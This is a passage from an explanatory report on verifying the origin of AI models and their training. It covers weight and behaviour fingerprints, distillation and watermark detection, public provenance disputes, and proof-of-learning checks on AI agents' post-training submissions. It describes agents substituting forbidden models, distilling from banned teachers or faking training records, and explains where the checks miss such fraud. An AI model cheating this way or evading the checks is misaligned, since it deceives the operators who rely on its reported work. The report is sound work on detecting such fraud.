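Two tests based on text also detected all 630 substitutions. Model Equality Testing uses MMD too, but compares written answers character by character. The second test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), ranks the suspect model's answers by how likely they are under the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

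The advantage of tool calls appeared when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction that a service provider puts before the user's message. They tried three system prompts on five models without changing the models' weights. The table shows how many of the five each test wrongly reported as a different model.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
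|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| All 15 trials | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) | 1 (7%) |

The difference between the methods is large, but the 7% comes from one error in 15 trials. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

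These errors lead a customer to make false accusations, and would lead an operator to miss copies. If an agent put the official instruct model behind an interface with its own system prompt, a text-based test might well report that the submission differed from the official model. AgentProv would be more likely to recognise the copy, but it works only on models that can call tools, and a base model that an agent trained only for arithmetic might not be able to.

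### What an identity test can settle

If an identity test finds a clear difference between the submission and the official instruct model under the same conditions, the submission is not an exact copy. Like a file hash that matches nothing, this result does not rule out a copy that was given a little extra training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens.

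An operator can also compare the submission with the base model it assigned. Successful training should change the model's behaviour, so if the test finds no difference, the agent may have handed back the base model unchanged.

A result of "no difference" needs careful interpretation, because some tests often miss real differences. Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers, programs trained to recognise which model wrote a passage, were right only about half the time when telling a quantized copy from the original. On small models, the MMD test had a power below 0.2, so it missed more than four out of five substitutions. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many paid services don't provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts the share at 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway.

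A test that misses quantization has a serious fault for a customer who paid for the full-precision model. An operator would mind less, because it wants a quantized copy of the official model to match the original. Low power is still a problem, because the test could fail to distinguish an honest submission from the official model.

The table shows the expected result of each kind of test in the two cases an operator most needs to tell apart. These expectations are inferences from how the methods work, and the papers did not test this comparison.

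| Test | What a match means | Honest fine-tune of the base model | Official instruct model with a little extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint, with a fingerprint of the base model | The submission descends from the base model | Match | Match |
| Stemma, with a fingerprint of the official model | The two models belong to the same family | Match | Match |
| AgentProv, against the official model | The two models choose tools alike | No match | No match, or a match if the training barely changed its choices |
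| Log probabilities, against the official model | The two models give the same probabilities | No match | No match |

None of these yes-or-no verdicts reliably separates the two cases. The operator could instead use the underlying distances to check whether the submission behaves more like the official model than a set of honest runs do. This is the same approach as setting a threshold for the cosine between two updates. It would work only if honest training left the model's behaviour further from the official model's than light retraining did.

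AgentProv's distances suggest that the result would depend on the kind of training. Three Hermes models received the same post-training on three different bases, and each model's tool choices were closer to those of its own base than to those of the other two. But models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resembled one another even when their bases differed, so the teacher seems to have influenced their choices more than the base did.

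### Finding the teacher

If the rules of the task forbid distillation from certain teachers, the operator needs evidence of whose outputs the agent trained on.

Researchers began to treat this as a separate problem in 2025. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tests whether a student with public weights learned from a given teacher, without access to the teacher's weights. It also covers picking the teacher from a list. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. It compares two models by which experts each uses for which subjects, and which experts each tends to use together. When only an interface is available, the method trains a stand-in to imitate each model and compares the stand-ins.

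Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the student as a reference. This suits an operator well, because it has the exact base model that the agent was supposed to start from. The operator collects answers from each possible teacher and calculates the loss of both the submission and the base model on those answers. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token, so a lower loss means that the model found the text more predictable. The score for a teacher is

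loss of the base model − loss of the submission.

The subtraction corrects for the fact that some teachers write more predictable text than others. Suppose the base model has a loss of 1.2 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, and the submission has losses of 0.9 and 0.7. Training reduced the loss by 0.3 for A and only 0.1 for B, which points to A as the teacher, although the submission's losses alone would point to B.

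Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 students from three teachers and used the method to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. It was correct every time, even though the test questions were not in the training data. Without the subtraction, the submission's loss identified the teacher for only two of the 19. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidate teachers for all seven public models known to have learned from its answers. In another experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

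These results assume that the real teacher is on the list. An operator usually has to decide first whether the agent used any of the listed teachers. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measure how far the best candidate's score is above the second-best, and require a clear lead on two sets of questions. This version found the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. These included all 12 students of the two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B.

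False positives depended on which student models were used to set the threshold. With the real teacher removed from the list of candidates, the method never identified another model as the teacher when the threshold had been set using some students of the real teacher. When it had been set without any, the method made five false identifications in 19 cases. An operator seldom knows in advance which teacher an agent might use, so the second result is probably closer to what the operator would see.

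Even these figures don't measure how often the test would flag an agent that did no distillation, because every student in the false positive test had learned from some teacher. To measure that, an operator would have to add models trained only on human-written data.

The method also needs the full text that the student learned from. When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, correct identifications fell from 100% to zero. Many closed reasoning models show only a summary of their reasoning, so an operator may be unable to collect the full text from them.

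Some teacher models leave a more specific trace in their students. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models, and four student models trained on o1's answers do the same. Three of Google's Gemma models showed a weaker form of this pattern, although Rawat and colleagues did not expect them to have learned from o1. The researchers therefore treat unusual characters as a clue that needs supporting evidence.

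### When the teacher's text carries a watermark

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking the model's answers. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence which tokens the model picks, creating a pattern that readers can't see but the owner can test for. A student model trained on enough of this text shows traces of the pattern in its own output.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) detects those traces from a student's answers alone. The method computes how a small, unrelated model's weights would have to change to make the student's answers more likely. It does the same for answers the teacher wrote with the real key, and for answers it wrote with many decoy keys. It then removes the changes that ordinary training on such tasks would cause, and checks which key's changes are closest in direction to the student's.

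If the student never saw text with the real key, that key is no more likely than any decoy to come first. Using 999 decoys therefore guarantees a false positive rate of 0.1%, without the need for a collection of unrelated models.

Chang and colleagues tested their method on 1,200 student models of one DeepSeek teacher, all trained to solve mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method found 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. If one submission in 100 involved forbidden distillation, about 89% of the new method's flags would be correct with the one-token watermark and 82% with the three-token watermark.

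Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the signal, but further training on text without the watermark weakened it in the student's answers. The method also works only if the teacher's owner watermarked the teacher's text and takes part in the test. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, but an operator would still need Anthropic's help to test for it. An agent that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machine may produce text with no watermark. An operator could avoid this by giving agents access only to teachers that it runs and watermarks itself.

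### Whether distillation breaks the rules

Even if a test correctly identifies the teacher, that doesn't show that the agent ran it. Many public datasets contain answers written by other models. If an agent honestly downloads mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and trains on them, the test should identify DeepSeek-R1, just as it would if the agent had run DeepSeek-R1 to generate them. An agent might also have one model rewrite another's answers, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

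Related teachers can also be hard to tell apart. Qwen distilled the official Qwen3-1.7B from larger Qwen3 models, so a submission that learned from one of those larger models might also score highly for Qwen3-1.7B. If the task allowed the larger model but forbade Qwen3-1.7B, the operator could wrongly blame the agent for using the forbidden teacher.

PostTrainBench shows that whether distillation breaks the rules can depend on how they are worded. Its judge's list could allow distillation from the official instruct model, although the agents' instructions forbid downloading that model. The rules are even less clear about training on answers from a different developer's model. They ban substituting a different model and downloading an instruct version of the assigned one, but neither ban clearly covers such training data.

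An operator that wants to enforce a rule on distillation therefore has to say which teacher models are allowed, whether the rule covers public datasets of generated answers, and whether the agent must list its training data sources.

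## How have these tests fared in real disputes over a model's origin?

Researchers usually test these methods on models whose history they know. In a dispute between companies, only the accused developer knows the model's history, and a wrong accusation can damage its reputation. Several such disputes became public in 2025 and 2026. They involved human developers rather than AI agents, but the accusers relied on the same kinds of evidence an operator would use.

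### A cosine of 0.99 between unrelated models

In South Korea's national AI contest, five teams had to train models from newly initialised weights. One of them, Upstage, entered Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a Korean start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a cosine similarity of up to 0.99 between the two models' normalisation layers.

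A normalisation layer keeps the hidden state at a steady size as it moves through the model. It divides the state by its overall size, then multiplies each number by a learned scale. Developers normally set every scale to 1 before training, and most are still positive and fairly close together afterwards. The vectors of scales from two separately trained models therefore point in nearly the same direction.

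Suppose, for example, that one model has the scales (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and another has (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1). The products of the matching entries add up to 4.00, and the squares of each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00 / 4.04, or 0.99. But the patterns are unrelated, since the first model's two high scales line up with one high and one low scale in the second. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the cosine between these is 0. A cosine calculated after subtracting each list's average is called the Pearson correlation.

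More generally, suppose that the standard deviation of each list is a share *k* of its average, and that the correlation between the lists is *ρ*. Then

cosine = (1 + *ρk*²) / (1 + *k*²).

When *k* is 0.1, the cosine is 1 for identical patterns, 0.99 for unrelated ones and 0.98 for exactly opposite ones. A cosine of 0.99 is therefore almost meaningless until someone has measured unrelated pairs for comparison.

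Ko's company, Sionic AI, later made that comparison in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis adds Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either model, and INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. The table gives each pair's values at the layer where its cosine was highest.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine of the scales | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
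| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and its base | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The disputed pair, Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, looks just like the unrelated pairs. Ko could have noticed the problem without a third model, because the average cosine between the two models' layers was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for layers in different positions. If Upstage had copied the layers, those in the same position should have been noticeably more similar than the others.

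Upstage replied the day after the accusation with a live-streamed briefing in Seoul. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints and argued that normalisation layers are similar in all language models. According to Digital Today, he also said that the disputed scales made up about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The scales' small share doesn't show that the rest of the model is different, because Ko compared only the scales.

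Kim's point about vocabulary was better. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries, and about 80,000 of them (41%) are also in GLM's. Those shared entries make up 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Both figures are below the 70% that Kim said related tokenizers generally exceed.

Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. In a new analysis, Sionic AI withdrew the argument based on cosine similarity but did not declare Solar Open independent, because the scales are too small a part of the model to settle the question. The positive evidence that Upstage had trained the model came from its training record.

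In the same contest, a similar number did reflect the reuse of another company's component. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) describes an analysis of the vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers, in Naver Cloud's entry. The encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% with those of an Alibaba encoder, and Naver admitted using Alibaba's.

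An encoder consists mostly of ordinary weight matrices, whose positive and negative values largely cancel out. Unrelated matrices of this kind have a cosine close to 0 because they have almost no shared average to raise it. A cosine above 0.99 is therefore strong evidence that an encoder was copied, but it is not evidence that normalisation scales were.

The government dropped Naver Cloud from the contest on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that the encoder's licence allowed Naver to use it, but the contest required newly initialised weights. Upstage went through to the next round.

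### The unproven case against Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group suspected upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and then training the result further.

HonestAGI's evidence came from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, whose method tracks the standard deviation of the attention weights from layer to layer. Each model gets four curves, one for each type of attention matrix. Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen2.5-14B's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

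Unlike Ko's first analysis, this one subtracted the average and included other models. Most pairs among the 12 models tested had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, well above zero, so unrelated models probably share part of the pattern. That could happen if training tends to make weights vary more in some parts of a model than in others. Subtracting the average does not remove a shared trend across the layers.

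The figures for Qwen's own models weaken the accusation further. Correlations between models in the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, even though Qwen pretrained many of them separately. A correlation of 0.9 may therefore come from similar training methods rather than copied weights, and 0.927 is not much higher. Huawei is a different company, so a shared method is less likely, but still possible.

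HonestAGI also checked that its method recognises real descendants. The curves stayed nearly the same when Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model, and remained similar when Qwen upcycled one of its own models. An upcycled Pangu could therefore have the curves that HonestAGI found. These checks don't show how often an independently trained model would have similar curves. The method's later success on LeafBench suggests that it detects something real, but not that it was right about Pangu.

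Two of the HonestAGI paper's arguments assume that Huawei built Pangu from Qwen, which is what they are supposed to prove. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and the paper presents the similarity between the two models as evidence that a fingerprint can survive that much further training. But if Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the similarity is a false positive. Pangu also has a different tokenizer from Qwen, which the paper explains by guessing that Huawei randomly initialised the embeddings of tokens that didn't match.

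Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said its team had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend platform and had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reports that Huawei also said it had properly licensed all open-source components. But using open-source code does not explain similarities in trained weights.

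Some developers objected to the method itself, arguing that the standard deviation of a model's weights isn't enough to establish similarity (zhangxinyue, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Someone who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that another Huawei team had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models (dworks, *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*). The allegation was anonymous, so it adds little to the statistical evidence.

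The accusation remains unproven. The correlation justified a closer look, which would not require Huawei's cooperation because both models' weights are public. One option is Zhu and colleagues' test for models of different sizes, which compares how individual hidden units behave and is much more detailed than comparing one standard deviation per matrix.

### Rio's blended model

In 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model with 397 billion weights. An early description, IplanRIO's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, says that the city's IT company "post-trained" it from Qwen 3.5. On 14 June another developer, Nex-AGI, objected on GitHub. Its *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) states that the Rio model was about 60% Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro, and 40% Qwen.

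Nex-N2-Pro is itself a post-trained version of Qwen 3.5, so a test of whether the Rio model descended from Qwen would have come back positive and seemed to confirm the city's description.

Nex-AGI got around this by subtracting Qwen's weights from both models. If the Rio model contains a share *α* of Nex-N2-Pro and the rest is Qwen, then

Rio − Qwen = *α* × (Nex − Qwen).

AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) gives Nex-AGI's estimates for four parts of the model. A cosine of 1 would mean the equation fits perfectly.

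| Part of the model | Estimated share of Nex-N2-Pro | Cosine of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 |

Nex-AGI says that this holds "to thousands of standard deviations", but that figure depends on the baseline. Compared with random directions, even a weak resemblance between two updates can be thousands of standard deviations from zero, because the models have so many weights. Other fine-tunes of the same base are a better baseline, and Nex-AGI reports that a blend could not explain those. The most similar updates in Altaf's experiments had a cosine of only 0.68.

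Cosines of 0.984 to 0.993 leave 1% to 3% of the squared length of the Rio model's update unexplained, and the estimated share varies slightly across parts of the model. Rounding could cause both, but so could a little extra training. The weights are therefore stronger evidence that the model is a blend, as Nex-AGI claims, than that the city did no training.

Nex-AGI also asked the model who it was. The deployed version had a hidden instruction that began "You are Rio". Without it, the model gave its name as Nex in 95 of 120 answers and never as Rio. A model's stated name is weak evidence alone, but here it matched the evidence from the weights. It also helped indicate which model was derived from the other. The equation shows only that the three models lie on a line, and would fit equally well if Nex-AGI had extended the Rio model's update to make its own.

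The city changed its account soon afterwards. In the revised model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, it acknowledges a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, apologises, and says that staff uploaded the merged model by mistake in place of a version that had been distilled further. This settled where the published weights came from, but the merged file can't show whether the city had also trained a better model.

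AkitaOnRails did not reproduce the weight analysis, so the admission is the main confirmation that the analysis was right. In his own coding test, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and the Qwen model scored 42, so the Rio model could have beaten Qwen through Nex-AGI's work alone.

The licences permitted the blending. Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5 both use Apache 2.0, which allows others to modify and redistribute a model but requires them to keep the original notices. The city released its version under the MIT licence and credited Qwen, but not Nex-AGI. The complaint was therefore about missing credit and a misleading description.

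### An identifier in Cursor's software

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model that customers use through its AI code editor. The launch announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and outsiders had no Composer 2 weights to compare with Kimi's.

A developer known as Fynn linked Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 after finding an internal identifier that referred to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's interface. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer, found it identical to Kimi's, and concluded that Cursor had trained Kimi further.

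They were right, but the tokenizer alone could not have proved it. Anyone can use a published tokenizer with newly initialised weights, and a developer can replace a copied model's tokenizer. The identifier was more specific because it named one version of one model, but it was only a label that Cursor could have removed or changed.

Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Its vice president Lee Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* later described Cursor's training as further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning.

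Moonshot's staff had publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying with Kimi K2.5's licence, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot then stated that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in DeepakNess' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*). The staff, whose posts disappeared, had been right about the model's origin, but Cursor had permission to use it. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that one of Cursor's founders acknowledged that the launch announcement should have mentioned Kimi.

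Robinson's figure for computing power may help customers judge how much Cursor contributed, but a similar figure would be useless for judging an agent's submission. Hugging Face spent about 221,000 processor-hours pretraining SmolLM3. An agent that honestly improves the base model in ten hours on one processor adds about 0.005% to that total.

### What started the disputes and what ended them

| Model | What raised suspicion | Did unrelated models look similar? | What settled its origin |
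|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | Cosine between normalisation scales | Yes | A public training record and the accuser's retraction |
| Naver's vision encoder | Cosine between weights | Unlikely for ordinary weight matrices | Naver's admission |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Correlation between layer statistics | To some extent | Still disputed |
| Rio 3.5 | Weights that fit a blend, and the model's stated name | No, according to Nex-AGI | The city's admission |
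| Composer 2 | An internal identifier | No comparison needed | Cursor's admission |

No measurement ended a dispute by itself, but those in the Rio and Naver cases were specific enough to be hard for the developers to deny. Ko's was weak enough for Upstage to answer within a day, but only because Upstage had kept its logs and checkpoints. A developer that had trained its model honestly but discarded those records would have found it harder to answer.

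These cases can't provide an error rate for accusations. They became public because someone noticed a resemblance and published it, and nobody knows how many copied models went unnoticed. The known outcomes also depend heavily on whether developers confessed.

### What the operator can do differently

An operator already has the weights it needs to run Nex-AGI's subtraction on every submission, without waiting for a suspicious identifier or a confession. If the agent blended the official model with the base, the equation should fit about as well as it did for Rio. If the agent blended in its own fine-tune, the fit will be worse, and the operator has to compare it with the results for honest runs.

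The operator can also choose its test and threshold before it sees a submission, and apply the same standard to every agent. Ko and HonestAGI were trying to support a particular suspicion, which makes it easy to pick whichever measurement looks most striking.

Unrelated models were enough to expose Ko's mistake, but they would mislead an operator, for whom the right comparison is with other honest fine-tunes of the assigned base. Fine-tuning left INTELLECT-3's normalisation scales almost unchanged, and in some of its deeper layers only about 0.1% of the values differed from GLM's. The scales of two honest fine-tunes of the same base could therefore have a correlation close to 1, and even Sionic AI's corrected measure would make an honest submission look like a copy of the official instruct model.

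A permissive licence does not excuse substitution, because a task can forbid a model that the agent has every legal right to use. Cursor had Moonshot's permission, and the Apache licence allowed Rio's blend. Naver Cloud also had the legal right to use a model that its contest forbade, and it lost its place.

Admissions are also less useful with agents. Kimi K2.5's comment in its PostTrainBench script amounted to a correct admission, but an operator can't count on another agent to leave one. An agent also can't defend itself as Upstage did if its run has ended and the operator has deleted the files. An operator that plans to penalise substitution should therefore keep each run's logs and checkpoints until it has checked any flag against them.

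## Can a record of the training run prove that the training took place?

Upstage answered the accusation against Solar Open with training logs and checkpoints, and an agent could submit the same kind of record with its model. Comparing weights can't expose an agent that copied a stranger's modest fine-tune of the permitted base model. But that agent would have no genuine record of the fine-tuning and would have to fabricate one. A training record is therefore evidence of training only to the extent that checks can detect a fabricated one.

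### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out how to check a record without repeating the whole run. They had ownership disputes in mind, where someone who trained a model has to prove it against someone who stole it. The trainer builds the record in four steps:

1. It saves the weights at regular intervals, for example every 100 updates.
2. It notes which examples went into each update, and hashes them so that nobody can change them later.
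3. It notes the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.
4. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. A thief who steals the model can't simply copy the record too.

The verifier first checks where the run started. It then picks some segments, each running from one saved checkpoint to the next. For each segment, it loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed examples with the listed settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the two sets of weights are close enough.

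The checkpoints must contain more than weights, because modern training methods also keep running averages of past updates, a random-number state and a position in the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that leaving any of these out can change the replayed run, even if the saved weights look right.

Jia and colleagues require a run to start either from random weights, which the verifier tests statistically, or from an earlier model that has its own valid record. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point that happened to perform well.

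An operator has a much easier test because it supplied the base model and only has to compare the first checkpoint with it. A record that begins at the official instruct model fails this test, even if genuine training follows. If the agent pretends to have started from the base model, the record must contain a jump to the official weights, and training on the listed data can't reproduce that jump. The same reasoning applies to a stranger's private fine-tune, which wouldn't be on any list of public models.

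Each segment also has to begin where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at the submitted model. Otherwise, an agent could supply segments from a real training run, discard the resulting model and submit a different one. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking another scientist's training run, and acknowledges that its protocol doesn't yet require the segments to connect in this way. The operator can check that they do by comparing hashes, which takes almost no compute.

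### Why a replay may not match exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in whichever order is fastest, and that order can change from one run to the next.

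These differences start tiny but grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed one update at a time, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the entire run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the error was 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Software settings meant to remove randomness only reduced the error to 0.569. A verifier should therefore restart from a recorded checkpoint for each segment, so that errors don't accumulate across segments.

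In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud measure the replay error relative to how far the weights moved. Let *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> and *W*<sub>*i*</sub> be the recorded weights at the start and end of a segment, and let *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the weights that the replay produces. The normalised error is

*e* = ‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ / [½(‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖)].

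The error is the distance between the final weights in the replay and in the record, divided by the average distance the weights moved in the two. If the weights moved by 10 in both and ended 0.05 apart, the error is 0.005. If the replay moved the weights by 1 but the record shows a jump of 10 at right angles to that movement, they end about 10.05 apart and the average distance is 5.5, so the error is 1.83.

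A segment passes if its error is below a chosen tolerance. Hardware noise will make honest segments fail if the tolerance is too strict, and false segments will pass if it is too loose. Nguyen and colleagues ran into both problems with a small image model whose calculations were not exactly reproducible. They set the tolerance from the verifier's own training run, and it varied from 0.05 to 0.84. The replay check wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs. It also passed one segment in which only 35 of the 50 recorded updates had taken place.

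For language models, one solution is to remove the noise. Xia and colleagues forced the processor to do its calculations in a fixed order and replayed 2,100 updates on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all of which matched the originals bit for bit. Recording made training a 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50% slower, mainly because of the fixed order, and the slowdown was largest on long texts. The verifier also needed the same type of processor and the same software as the original run.

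In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead allow for the noise. They compare gradients, the values from which training calculates the direction and size of each update. They set the tolerance by replaying honest training on different processors and measuring how much the gradients vary. With fixed training settings, the check falsely rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. When they reused a tolerance across different datasets, text lengths and processors, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1%.

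An operator owns the machine that the agent trains on, so it can replay the training run on the same type of processor. If the operator also requires the agent to use fixed-order calculations, it can set the tolerance to zero and investigate any mismatch. The operator would have to announce this requirement before the run, because the agent's usual training software may not use a fixed order by default.

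### How many segments to check

Replaying every segment costs about as much as training, so most schemes check a random sample. Suppose a record has *N* segments, of which *m* are false, and the operator replays *k* of them. The chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 1 of 100 segments is false and the operator checks 10, the chance is 10%. If 10 are false, it rises to 67%.

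When the sample is small, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer: 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *s* is the share of false segments. Nguyen and colleagues use it to calculate that a verifier needs 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching a record that is 10% false. They also tested it on models with up to 500,000 weights, checking 10 segments per run. When 10% of the run was made up, the formula predicted that up to 35% of the records would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. When half the run was made up, none passed.

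Random checks are weakest against substitution because only one segment has to be false, the one where the record jumps to the borrowed model. The segments before and after it can be real training. To have a 95% chance of finding the jump, the operator would have to replay 95 of the 100 segments, so for a ten-hour run it might as well replay them all.

Measuring how far the weights moved in each segment makes a large jump easier to find. Jia and colleagues sort the segments by the size of the change and replay the largest first. Suppose honest training changes the weights by 0.1% of their size in each segment. Altaf found that official post-training changed Qwen3-0.6B by 12.7%, so a jump from the base to the official model would be 127 times as large as a normal segment's change. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose official update was only 1.2%, it would still be 12 times as large. Replaying that segment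 would show that training on the recorded data doesn't produce the change. But a jump to a very lightly fine-tuned model might not stand out.

Other signals can help decide which updates to check. Xia and colleagues rank updates by size and by how abruptly the model's loss changed, then run most of the checks on the top 15%. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, that group contained 9 of the 15 updates made with the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 that the trainer had skipped.

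The ranking saved time only against some kinds of cheating. On a smaller model, it cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which updates were false to decide how many checks each audit needed. An operator wouldn't have that knowledge, so it should keep some checks random.

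The agent must also not know which segments the operator will check, so it should hand over hashes of the complete record before the operator draws the sample. Nguyen and colleagues point out the danger of revealing a fixed number of draws during training: after the last draw, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

Checking more segments also gives an honest agent more chances to fail. If each honest segment has an independent 0.5% chance of failing because of noise, 29 checks would wrongly flag about 14% of honest runs. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed segment several times. If the replays end close to one another but far from the recorded checkpoint, noise is unlikely to explain the failure.

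### Could other data have produced the same model?

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop someone who wants to do less work than training requires. Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, proof-of-training-data: the verifier should be able to tell which data produced a model, even if the trainer starts with a genuine record and uses extra computing power to hide the truth. This matters for forbidden distillation because an agent that trained on a banned teacher's answers did run the training, so it would only need to lie about the data.

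To prove that the training took place, a record must be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if training on the stated data could have produced the recorded checkpoints. It is unique if the trainer can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through valid training. Replaying the recorded steps tests faithfulness but can't establish uniqueness. For example, a record might start and end at the finished model, with no training in between. A replay would find no false step in it, but the record would be compatible with any dataset.

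To make records unique, Choi and colleagues fix the starting weights and the order of the data before training begins. Both come from a random seed that depends on the dataset itself:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ∘ *r*).

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub> are the training examples, *H* is a hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The trainer picks the short random number *r*, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. If it changes one character in one example, it gets a different seed and an unrelated order.

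Making the order of the training examples depend on their finished content stops a trainer from designing examples to fit weights it already has. To design them, the trainer would need to know what the weights will be when each example is used. Those weights depend on the order, which isn't set until the examples are finished. Choi and colleagues argue informally that getting around this would take an impractical number of attempts, but they have not proved it.

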